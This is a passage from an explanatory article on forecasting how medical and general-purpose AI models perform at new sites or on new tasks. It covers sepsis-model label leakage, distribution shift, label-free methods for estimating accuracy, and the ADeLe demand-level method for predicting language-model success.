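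The lactate result is hard to interpret because a second measure, which tends to rise when the condition is more common among the patients tested, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The cutoff therefore probably changed which patients were left in the analysis as well as when the model scored them. The 14-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much the model relies on lactate orders, but it is a reason to repeat the test locally.

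Neither study can show that the model finds sepsis that doctors miss. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but nobody suspected or treated it, the patient would count as not having sepsis, and a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke and in Ohio

Sepsis Watch kept its accuracy when it moved, with AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 encounters in Ohio.

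Yet the inputs to Duke's model would have raised some of the same doubts as Epic's. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke built it from 86 variables, including the drugs staff had given. The model also receives indicators showing which measurements are missing, so it could learn that a lactate result means someone was worried about the patient.

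The Ohio test didn't rule this out either. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed at least two abnormal signs, a blood culture order and evidence of organ damage. Valan and colleagues counted predictions made until the patient met all three conditions, including any made after a doctor had ordered the culture. The results show that Sepsis Watch works about as well in Ohio as at Duke, but not how well it works before doctors suspect sepsis. A shortcut can work equally well at different hospitals if their doctors order tests for the same reasons.

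The two models also faced different patients. The first Michigan study covered people in hospital, whereas the Ohio study included everyone who came to the emergency department and stayed at least an hour. Many emergency visitors have minor problems and are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above an admitted patient without sepsis 75% of the time, and above someone who goes home 97% of the time. Tested only on admitted patients, its AUROC is 0.75. If 70% of the patients without sepsis go home, it is

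0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.90.

Real results follow this pattern. Epic's updated model scored 0.89 across all patients in Dutta and colleagues' study but 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department. At Duke, Sepsis Watch scored 0.88 on admitted patients and 0.94 on a later group that included everyone who visited the emergency department. Some of the difference between 0.63 in Michigan and more than 0.9 in Ohio therefore comes from which patients each test included.

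### What a forecaster could have known

| | First Epic model | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's AUROC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.88 on admitted patients, 0.94 on later emergency visits |
| Developer's definition of sepsis | Billing codes, with onset when a clinician intervened | Abnormal signs, a culture order and organ damage |
| Definition in the new test | Criteria close to those of Medicare and the public health authorities | Same as the developer's |
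| Patients in the new test | Hospital inpatients | Emergency department visitors |
| AUROC in the new test | 0.63 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

Hospitals could have found some of the warning signs in the Epic model before using it. Epic said in 2021 that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The inputs included antibiotics, and anyone who also knew how Epic had set the time of onset could have predicted that the model would score lower once its predictions had to come before clinicians acted. The size of the drop would have been much harder to predict.

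A forecaster who looked only at the list of inputs would have misjudged Sepsis Watch, since its inputs also included drugs and signs of which tests staff had done. The similarity between the developer's test and the new one was a better clue. Duke's later test used the same definition of sepsis and the same kind of patients as the Ohio study, so its 0.94 was a reasonable forecast for Ohio. Epic's figure measured something different from what the Michigan study later measured. This explanation is based on looking back at two models and needs testing on others.

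### Tracing when and why staff recorded each input

The first check finds ordinary data leakage, and requires only the model's documentation and someone who knows how the hospital works. For each important input, that person should find out when staff took the measurement, when the result was ready and when the model could read it. These times can be hours apart. Yang and colleagues warn against testing a model on the final version of a database, which may contain values that nobody could see at the time.

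It also matters why the information exists. If doctors order a lactate test only for patients who look ill, the presence of a result is a sign of their suspicion, which it would not be if the hospital tested everyone on arrival. Even routine-looking data can be affected, because nurses take vital signs more often when they are worried. The outcome should be checked in the same way, since a definition that requires a culture order depends on a doctor's decision.

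Tracing can show that a model could be using clinicians' suspicions, but not whether it does or how much accuracy it owes to them.

### Cutting the data at the first sign of suspicion

To find that out, researchers can apply a first-suspicion cutoff. They choose signs that someone suspected the condition, such as a note or a test order, and find the earliest one for each patient. They then recalculate the score using only the predictions made before that sign. Because no single sign is perfect, Yang and colleagues recommend fixing the main one in advance and repeating the analysis with others. The difference between 0.53 and 0.61 in Kamran and colleagues' results shows how much the choice of sign can matter.

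Reporting how many hours of predictions the cutoff removes also helps. If the definition of sepsis already places the onset at the first culture order, the cutoff removes almost no predictions, so an unchanged score is not reassuring. Ideally, researchers would compare the same patients before and after the cutoff and have the model predict over the same number of hours. Otherwise, a change in the score may reflect a change in the task.

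A good score on data from before the cutoff doesn't prove that the model was ahead of the doctors. They may have been worried for hours before ordering anything, and their worry may have affected how closely nurses watched the patient. On the other hand, if the hospital orders a test for everyone as a precaution, treating that order as a sign of suspicion sets the cutoff too early and makes the model look worse than it is.

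### Removing suspect inputs

Developers can also retrain the model without the inputs that depend most on clinicians' decisions. If the retrained model predicts about as well before the first sign that clinicians suspect a problem, the hospital can use it and worry less about differences in ordering habits.

If removing lactate results lowers a model's accuracy, the reason is unclear. A lactate result shows both that somebody thought the test was worth doing and what the patient's lactate level was. Removing the result discards both, although a high level is evidence of illness no matter who asked for the test. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still be using signs of clinicians' suspicion in other inputs, such as how often nurses measured blood pressure. For these reasons, Yang and colleagues say that removing inputs once cannot establish how much clinical judgment contributed to a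 model's accuracy.

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it without the vendor. Blanking out inputs in the finished model is a poor substitute for retraining, because the model then receives records unlike those it was built on. The hospital can instead fit a simple model to vital signs and other data that don't depend on clinicians' orders, as Kamran and colleagues did. If the commercial model predicts no better than the simple one before clinicians first show signs of suspecting the illness, the hospital has little reason to buy it for early warning.

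### Retesting on new patients

The last check is to run the finished model on new patients at the hospital that plans to use it, with the same cutoff and a definition of the outcome chosen in advance. Ideally this is a silent trial, in which the model scores live cases but clinicians don't see the output. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's updated model this way.

Hiding the output matters because an alert can change the data. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and under some definitions those orders count toward labeling the patient as septic. The model then looks right partly because of its own alert. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a study of Sepsis Watch in use at Duke, warns that such feedback loops also complicate later retraining. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's updated model while its alerts were live,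 but were reassured because the rate of sepsis had not changed and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

A silent trial still can't show whether a model finds cases that clinicians miss if the definition of a case depends on what those clinicians order. Yang and colleagues propose having reviewers read each record only up to a given hour, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient was already departing from the expected course. The records would come from patients with and without later complications. This would give a reference standard that doesn't depend on the clinicians' later decisions, but it would be slow, and reviewers may disagree. Yang and colleagues have not yet tried this method on patient data.

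Even a good result applies only to that hospital, and only while its ordering habits stay the same. It does not show whether the alerts would help patients.

### Using the result in a forecast

These checks change the first term of the forecast, the development score. Suppose a vendor reports an AUROC of 0.83, but the model scores 0.68 on the vendor's own data before the first sign of suspicion. The hospital wants early warnings, and its nurses score 0.70 when they rate every patient's risk before anyone orders a test. With a transfer loss of 8 points, the expected margin is

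83 − 8 − 70 = +5 points using the vendor's figure

68 − 8 − 70 = −10 points using the score before suspicion.

If the typical error is 6.2 points, as in the first worked forecast, the model's chance of beating the nurses falls from 79% to 5%.

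## Estimating how much accuracy is lost at a new site

The worked forecasts so far have assumed a transfer loss of 8 points. For a particular hospital, a forecaster can try to estimate the loss instead. Several methods estimate accuracy from the hospital's unlabelled records, which describe its patients but don't show which of them have the disease. How well these methods work depends on how the new site differs from the old one.

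### Three kinds of distribution shift

A new site may have a different mix of inputs, while patients with the same inputs still have the same chance of disease. Researchers call this covariate shift. It changes the model's score if the model works better for some patients than for others. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) trained a model on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.60 for those under 40. A hospital with many young patients should expect a lower score even if nothing else is different.

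The disease may also be more or less common at the new site. This is called label shift if sick and healthy patients each look the same as they do elsewhere. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, can change a lot. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

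| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

The model classifies 90% of patients correctly at both hospitals, with the same AUROC. A developer's accuracy figures can therefore stay the same at a hospital where five out of six alerts are false.

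Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome may change, which researchers call concept shift. A patient at the new hospital then has a different chance of the outcome than a patient with an identical record at the original one, for example because the new hospital treats such patients differently. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would be dangerously wrong at a hospital that did not send them straight to intensive care.

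### Losses that researchers have measured

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven neural network architectures on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every model on all four. The collections are CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. The table gives the AUROC for six labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, averaged over the seven architectures.

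| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The average loss was between 8 and 39 points, depending on the pair of collections. The architecture mattered much less. Averaged over all 12 pairs, the seven architectures' outside scores ranged only from 0.57 to 0.66. The range was wider for some pairs, such as training on MIMIC-CXR and testing on PadChest, where the worst architecture scored 0.49 and the best 0.86.

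The loss also depended on the direction of the move. Models trained on CheXpert lost 11 points on PadChest, while models trained on PadChest lost 35 points on CheXpert. A measure of how different two sites are could not have predicted this gap if it gives the same value in both directions.

Some of the loss may come from the reference standard, because software extracted most of the answers from radiologists' reports, and not all the collections used the same software. But MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same software, and models trained on the first still lost 33 points when tested on the second. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to recognise which collection an image came from, and it was almost always right. The images therefore contain traces of their source, such as text markers and differences in processing, which a model can use as shortcuts.

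Cut-offs transferred even worse than rankings. One model trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.66 on MIMIC-CXR, so it still ranked cases somewhat better than chance. But with the cut-offs chosen on ChestX-ray14, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, which means it flagged nearly everyone.

Models that use patient records can fail too. *When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) predicted the average blood pressure of intensive care patients from their other measurements, laboratory results and personal details. The model's *R*² for systolic pressure fell from 0.248 on the database used for development to −0.024 on 1,060 patients from another database, slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. The typical error rose from 14.8 to 18.7 mmHg.

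Six of the model's 22 inputs were missing from the new database, and Azam and Singh had filled them in with typical values from the old one. To see whether this explained the failure, they built a model from only the 16 inputs the databases shared. Its *R*² fell from 0.214 to −0.115, so missing inputs were not the main problem. They then retrained the model with more weight on the development patients who most resembled the new ones. The *R*² was still −0.141, which suggests that more had changed than the mix of patients. A linear correction to the predictions raised it only to 0.024.

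*External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (Ishikawa, 2026) tested a model that checks whether the lung slides against the chest wall, since a lack of sliding can indicate a collapsed lung. The model's AUROC was 0.96 on 48 clips from one hospital and 0.71 on 213 clips from public online videos. Different ultrasound probes explained little of the drop, because the model scored only 0.72 on outside clips made with the same type of probe. The true loss could be smaller or larger, because the hospital score is uncertain with only 48 clips, and Ishikawa labeled the online clips from titles, captions and narration without having doctors check them.

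These losses are far larger than 8 points, but they are not a fair sample. Two of the three studies set out to document how models fail, and every model was trained on data from a single source. The sepsis models that Shashikumar and colleagues and Valan and colleagues moved to new hospitals lost little or no accuracy. A good base rate would require many more tests at new sites. Azam and Singh cite a review of 572 studies of prediction models in intensive care, only 84 of which tested the model on data from hospitals in a different location.

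### Reweighting the development cases

If the new site differs only in its mix of patients, a forecaster can reweight the development cases to match it. Each development case gets a weight:

**weight = how common such patients are at the new site ÷ how common they are in the development data**

The estimated accuracy is the weighted share of development cases that the model got right. Suppose 80% of the development patients are under 70, and the model is correct for 92% of them and 72% of the older patients. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 72% = 88%. At the new site, half the patients are 70 or over, so younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated accuracy there is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82%, a loss of 6 points.

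Dozens of inputs produce too many combinations to count how common each one is, so researchers often train a second model to tell the two sites' patients apart and derive the weights from its predictions. The weights become unreliable when a few development cases have to represent many new patients, and weighting cannot account for types of patients absent from the development data.

If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the weights depend on whether each development patient had it. The new frequency can be worked out from how often the model raises an alert. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and a share *f* of patients with the disease, the share it flags is

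0.9 × *f* + 0.1 × (1 − *f*)

If the model flags 11.6% of patients at the new site, then *f* is 2%.

### Counting confident predictions

A model's own confidence offers another way to estimate accuracy. If it gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, one might expect it to be right 90% of the time. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence. It uses a confidence threshold *t*, chosen on development cases that the model did not train on, so that

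**share of development cases with confidence above *t* = accuracy on those cases**

The estimate for the new site is then

**estimated accuracy = share of new cases with confidence above *t***

Suppose a model is 88% accurate in development. The forecaster finds the confidence threshold that 88% of the development cases exceed. If 79% of cases at the new site exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 79%, a loss of 9 points. The estimate is correct if the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it at the new site, as it does in development.

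Garg and colleagues tested the method mainly on everyday photographs. On new versions of a standard photo collection, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 points when the model's average confidence was used as the estimate. Its average errors were much larger, at 7 to 18 points across four tests, when the new images showed subtypes of a category that were missing from the model's training data. The same problem could arise at a hospital whose patients have a form of a disease that the training data didn't include.

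They also analysed an artificial task with one genuine clue and one shortcut. The method still estimates accuracy correctly when the shortcut becomes less reliable at the new site, as long as the genuine clue behaves as before. The estimate is too high if the new site lacks strong examples of the genuine clue.

### Using agreement between models

The third method needs several models trained for the same task. Earlier work found that when many models move to new data, their old and new accuracies often fall along a straight line. A forecaster who knew the line could use it to estimate any model's new accuracy, but plotting it directly requires correct answers from the new site. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that for neural networks, the agreement between pairs of models, meaning the share of cases on which both give the same answer, usually falls along almost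 the same line. The forecaster can therefore estimate the line from agreement, which requires no correct answers.

The line is straight only after a transformation, written Φ⁻¹, that turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula is

**Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the new site) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(development accuracy) + *b***

and the forecaster finds *a* and *b* by fitting the same equation to the agreement rates. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of development cases and 80% of new cases, and another pair on 80% and 69%. The line through these two points has *a* = 0.79 and *b* = −0.17. For a model with a development accuracy of 88%, Φ⁻¹ is 1.175, so the right-hand side is 0.76, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 78%. In practice the forecaster would use many pairs. Versions of one network saved at different stages of its training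 can serve as the set of models.

The agreement rates also provide a check on the estimate. If they do not lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the estimate deserves little trust. The rates were not close to a line for images of cancer tissue, where the method's average error was 5.5 points, compared with 2 points or less on most of the collections where they were. Average thresholded confidence had a larger error on the tissue images, 11.9 points, and has no comparable check.

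High agreement alone doesn't show that models are accurate, because they can share the same mistakes. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), which compares general-purpose models for medical images, warns against treating agreement as evidence of accuracy and attributes some of the similarity between models to a shared lineage.

### Why every method needs an assumption

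No method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. For example, the model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 26% of patients at the site where it was developed, where 20% have the disease. At a new site it flags 11.6%, and nobody knows yet which patients are ill. The table shows two possible explanations for the drop.

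| | The mix of patients changed, and an alert means the same as before | The disease became rarer, and the model detects it as well as before |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 90% |

The records at the new site look identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can show which is true. If the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed in any way, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

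Garg and colleagues prove that labelled development data and unlabelled data from the new site determine a model's accuracy there only if some assumption about the shift also determines each new patient's chance of disease. Anyone who knew those chances could build the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy without assumptions is as hard as building that predictor.

None of the three methods can therefore detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a new treatment prevents half the deaths that a model predicts, but patients' records on arrival look the same as before, the weights, confidence levels and agreement rates don't change, so each method would show no loss of accuracy.

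Which assumption is more plausible can depend on whether the inputs are causes or effects of the outcome. When a disease causes the inputs, as an infection causes a fever, it is often reasonable to assume that sick patients look alike at every site and only the proportion of patients who are sick differs. When the inputs are causes of the outcome, as age and smoking are for later heart disease, it is more reasonable to assume that patients with the same inputs face the same risk at every site.

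### How well these estimates work on medical data

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They trained a model to sort skin lesions into seven types, then estimated its accuracy on seven collections from other institutions without using the correct diagnoses. Estimates based on the model's raw confidence were off by 20.8 points on average, and those based on average thresholded confidence were off by 8.3.

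Li and colleagues improved on this by setting separate thresholds for each diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. They then reduced the average error to 3.9 points by combining three estimates. They used different combinations for different tasks, so a hospital that has to pick one in advance may get a somewhat larger error.

Accuracy was also the easiest measure to estimate. Averaged over the skin task and two tasks with everyday pictures, the combined method was off by 3 points for accuracy, 8 for AUROC, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for positive predictive value. An 8-point error in AUROC is as large as the entire transfer loss assumed in the earlier worked forecasts. The error in sensitivity is large enough that a forecaster can't rely on this kind of estimate alone to predict how many cancers a model will miss.

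Li and colleagues designed their method for changes in scanners and imaging routines. They advise against relying on it when the new site has a different population or defines the diagnoses differently. They also treat strong disagreement between confidence measures as a warning that the shift may be more severe.

Other methods have a narrower purpose. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without labels from the new hospital, for three moves between hospitals. The best rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, which means that two adjacent models in the ranking were swapped. Such a ranking helps a hospital choose between models, but the best of the six could still be worse than its radiologists.

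If the forecaster knows what will change, simulating the change may help. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests models on images altered to imitate a different scanner or patient group. For chest X-rays, the simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every comparison involving a change of scanner and in 83% of those involving a change in patient group.

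### Validating by similarity to the development data

If another hospital has already tested the model, its result helps a forecaster, but a single score does not show why the model did well or badly there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the result by how closely each patient resembles the data used to develop the model.

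They measure resemblance with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns from development patients, so it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly. They count a new patient as similar if the reconstruction error is below the level that 90% of development patients fall below, and as dissimilar otherwise. They then score the prediction model separately on each group. The developer can share the autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing patient records.

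Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. At all five, the model's average squared error (the Brier score) was larger among patients dissimilar to those it was trained on.

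They also reweighted each outside hospital's patients to resemble the development group. This reverses the reweighting described above and tests whether the model still works on the kind of patients it was built for. At three hospitals, most or all of the gap between the development and outside results disappeared, so differences in patients probably explained it. At the hospital they call Hospital 5, much of the gap remained. Even after reweighting, 2.8% of its patients died, compared with 3.4% in the development group. Patients with similar records apparently had a different risk there, which would mean the relation between inputs and outcome had changed.

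The Brier score makes the split useful for forecasting, because the overall error is an average of the errors in the two groups:

**error at a site = share similar × error for similar patients + share dissimilar × error for dissimilar patients**

A third hospital can run the autoencoder on its own records, without outcome data, to find its shares of similar and dissimilar patients. If earlier tests found errors of 0.03 for similar patients and 0.06 for dissimilar ones, a hospital where 10% are dissimilar should expect an error of 0.033, and one where 40% are dissimilar should expect 0.042. This assumes that dissimilar patients are alike across hospitals, which may be wrong because patients can be unusual in many ways.

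A higher Brier score does not always mean a worse model. A model that gives every patient the correct average risk has a Brier score of 0.029 when 3% of patients die and 0.056 when 6% die. If the dissimilar patients were sicker, part of their higher score would have been unavoidable. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found differences in AUROC, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. But deaths were so rare that a tenth of one hospital's patients would include only about five to ten, too few for a precise estimate.

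### What a small sample of local answers adds

A hospital can learn much more by establishing the correct answer for some of its own patients, from past records or during a silent trial. Even a few answers can settle questions that unlabelled data cannot. In the example where the model flagged 11.6% of patients, 69% of alerts would be correct under one explanation and 16% under the other. If the hospital checks 20 randomly chosen alerts, it should find about 14 correct under the first explanation and about 3 under the second.

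Local answers also reveal changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), results at the development sites suggested that a model's answers would match the reference 97.0% of the time at the receiving site, but only 60.2% did. In a sample of 20 cases, that would mean about 12 matches instead of 19.

Estimating the size of a loss precisely takes more cases. Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 local cases right. The typical error, calculated as for the 76 emergency patients in Boston, is 4.5 points. The forecaster can reduce this error by combining the sample with the estimate of 79% from average thresholded confidence. If the typical error of that estimate is 5 points, and each estimate is weighted by one divided by its squared error, the combined estimate is 75%, with a typical error of 3.3 points. Combining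 the estimates makes sense only if they are reasonably close. If the model had got only 50 of the 100 cases right, the assumption behind the 79% would almost certainly be wrong, and the forecaster should use the sample alone.

Rare diseases need a different approach. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 100 will include about two of them, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Checking only flagged patients gives a good estimate of how many alerts are correct, but doesn't reveal the cases the model missed. In the example with 1,000 patients, two of the 884 patients the model did not flag had the disease. To find both, the hospital would probably have to check most of the 884.

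The number of labelled cases needed rises quickly with the precision required. At an accuracy of about 75%, reducing the typical error in the estimate to 2 percentage points takes about 470 cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes nearly 1,900.

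## Predicting a general-purpose model's success on an untested task

The methods for estimating transfer loss start from a score on the task itself, and a general-purpose model may not have one. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. It can find the model's scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), but none uses questions from its own nurses. Researchers have tried to predict success on such tasks by rating what each question requires of the model, working from a written description of the task, or asking people what they expect.

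### Why an average score says little about a new task

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gets 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score doesn't help predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. Someone who knows only the average must put the chance of success at about 80% for every question, from the easiest to the hardest. The average also poorly predicts the model's scores on other mathematics tests.

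A model's average score depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% on a set of about 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If the test had repeated the 699 hardest questions many times, the model's score would have fallen below 40%. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one.

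Benchmarks also test several abilities at once. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge and comprehension. A low score doesn't show which of these the model lacks, so a forecaster can't tell whether the new task will expose the same weakness.

### Matching demands to abilities

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, describes questions and models on the same 18 scales.

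The method starts by rating questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding text, and five cover knowledge, with medicine counted under applied sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Volume matters because longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets an easy addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

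Each question has a demand level from 0 to 5 or more on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, so about one in 100 can answer at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions of each level. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand and resolved their disagreements. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

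The researchers then run a model on all the questions and measure its ability level on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher demand level. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability level is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. Adding more hard questions would lower the model's average score but would not shift the curve.

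A forecaster can then compare the model's ability levels with the demand levels of a new question. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for this. On each scale, the chance of success is

**1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability level − demand level))**

which is 50% when the two levels are equal. The table applies it to an invented model and two invented questions, using only three of the scales.

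| Scale | Model's ability level | Question 1: demand level | Question 1: chance | Question 2: demand level | Question 2: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 5 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 98% |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | 1 | 88% | 5 | 12% |

Question 1 might be about a rare drug interaction, and question 2 might require a difficult calculation with a common drug. The demand levels of each question total 8, but the model is much more likely to fail question 2.

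We still have to combine the three chances into one prediction. An ordinary average gives 75% for question 1 and 66% for question 2. The 66% is probably too high, because knowing a lot about drugs doesn't help someone who can't do the calculation. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three chances and takes the cube root, gives more weight to the weakest ability. It gives 73% for question 1 and 47% for question 2.

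On the real questions, the geometric mean of all the scales predicted which answers would be right with an average AUROC of 0.74. Its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average, so it was much better at ranking questions than at estimating the chance of success.

### Training an assessor on the ratings

An assessor, a second model that predicts whether the first will succeed on a given case, does better than the formula. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models. Each assessor takes a question's 18 demand levels and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess (lower for multiple-choice questions), and outputs the probability that the language model will answer correctly.

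They compared it with two assessors that work from the wording of the question. One is a smaller Llama model trained to predict success. The other uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives the preprint's AUROCs, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
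|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

For familiar tasks, the assessor had trained on other questions from the same task. For the other two columns, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from its training. Predictions from the demand levels and from the trained Llama model were equally accurate on familiar tasks, but those from the demand levels lost less accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks. Predictions from word embeddings were slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because the assessor had learned links between topics and success in its training data that did not hold elsewhere.

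The figures seem to have changed little between the two versions of the paper. The AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks is 0.882 in the preprint and 0.881 in the supplement to the *Nature* version. Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. It probably mistook the AUROCs on familiar tasks, which are 0.88 and 0.87 in the preprint, for accuracy on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

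A hospital's own task resembles a new benchmark more than a familiar task, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. If the hospital only wants to forecast the model's overall score, calibration matters more than AUROC. The hospital can rate a sample of its own questions, have the assessor predict the chance of success on each, and average the predictions. On new benchmarks, the probabilities based on demand levels were off by about 4 points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model. The error on any single task could be larger, because overestimates on some benchmarks may cancel underestimates on others.

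### What the assessor learns from

Some of the assessor's accuracy comes from the form of the questions. When Zhou and colleagues gave it only atypicality, volume and how hard the answer is to guess, it scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The nurses' questions would not be multiple choice, so part of this information would be useless. But the assessor did almost as well without these three inputs, scoring 0.83 and 0.73, so it doesn't depend on them.

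The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation for clinical use. Software had to grade the answers, so the researchers left out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones. They also used only text. Their collection includes a set of medical calculations, but nothing like writing a discharge summary or talking to a patient. The results are therefore most relevant to short questions with a definite answer.

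### Why prediction weakened most for reasoning models

For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers, the AUROC of the assessor based on demand levels fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. It fell less for GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, from 0.88 to 0.83.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes. The 20 benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly, so a withheld benchmark may contain combinations that were missing from the assessor's training data. The benchmarks also had too few questions that were hard enough to make the strongest models fail. An assessor learns a model's limits from its failures, but o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and often succeeded even at the highest demand level.

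The shortage of hard questions can't be the whole explanation. One small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, got 56% of the questions right, so its assessor had thousands of failures to learn from, but the assessor's AUROC still fell from 0.81 to 0.68. Llama-3.2-90B, which doesn't reason at length, got 65% right, and its assessor's AUROC fell by only 0.06.

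Overfitting may also contribute, since an assessor with many inputs can learn patterns that hold only in its training data. When the researchers kept only the six most useful inputs, the AUROC for o1 rose from 0.71 to 0.74 on new benchmarks but fell on familiar tasks.

All 15 models are now old. The newest came out in the winter of 2024–25, and the set includes GPT-3.5 and two earlier OpenAI models. The questions' demand levels do not go out of date, so a forecaster can measure a newer model by running it on the same questions. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability levels. But if o1 already failed too rarely to show its limits clearly, a model from late 2026 will fail even less often. Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder questions and extend the scales beyond level 5. Until someone tests the method on current models with such questions, 0.75 is probably optimistic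 for those models.

### Predicting a score from a written description

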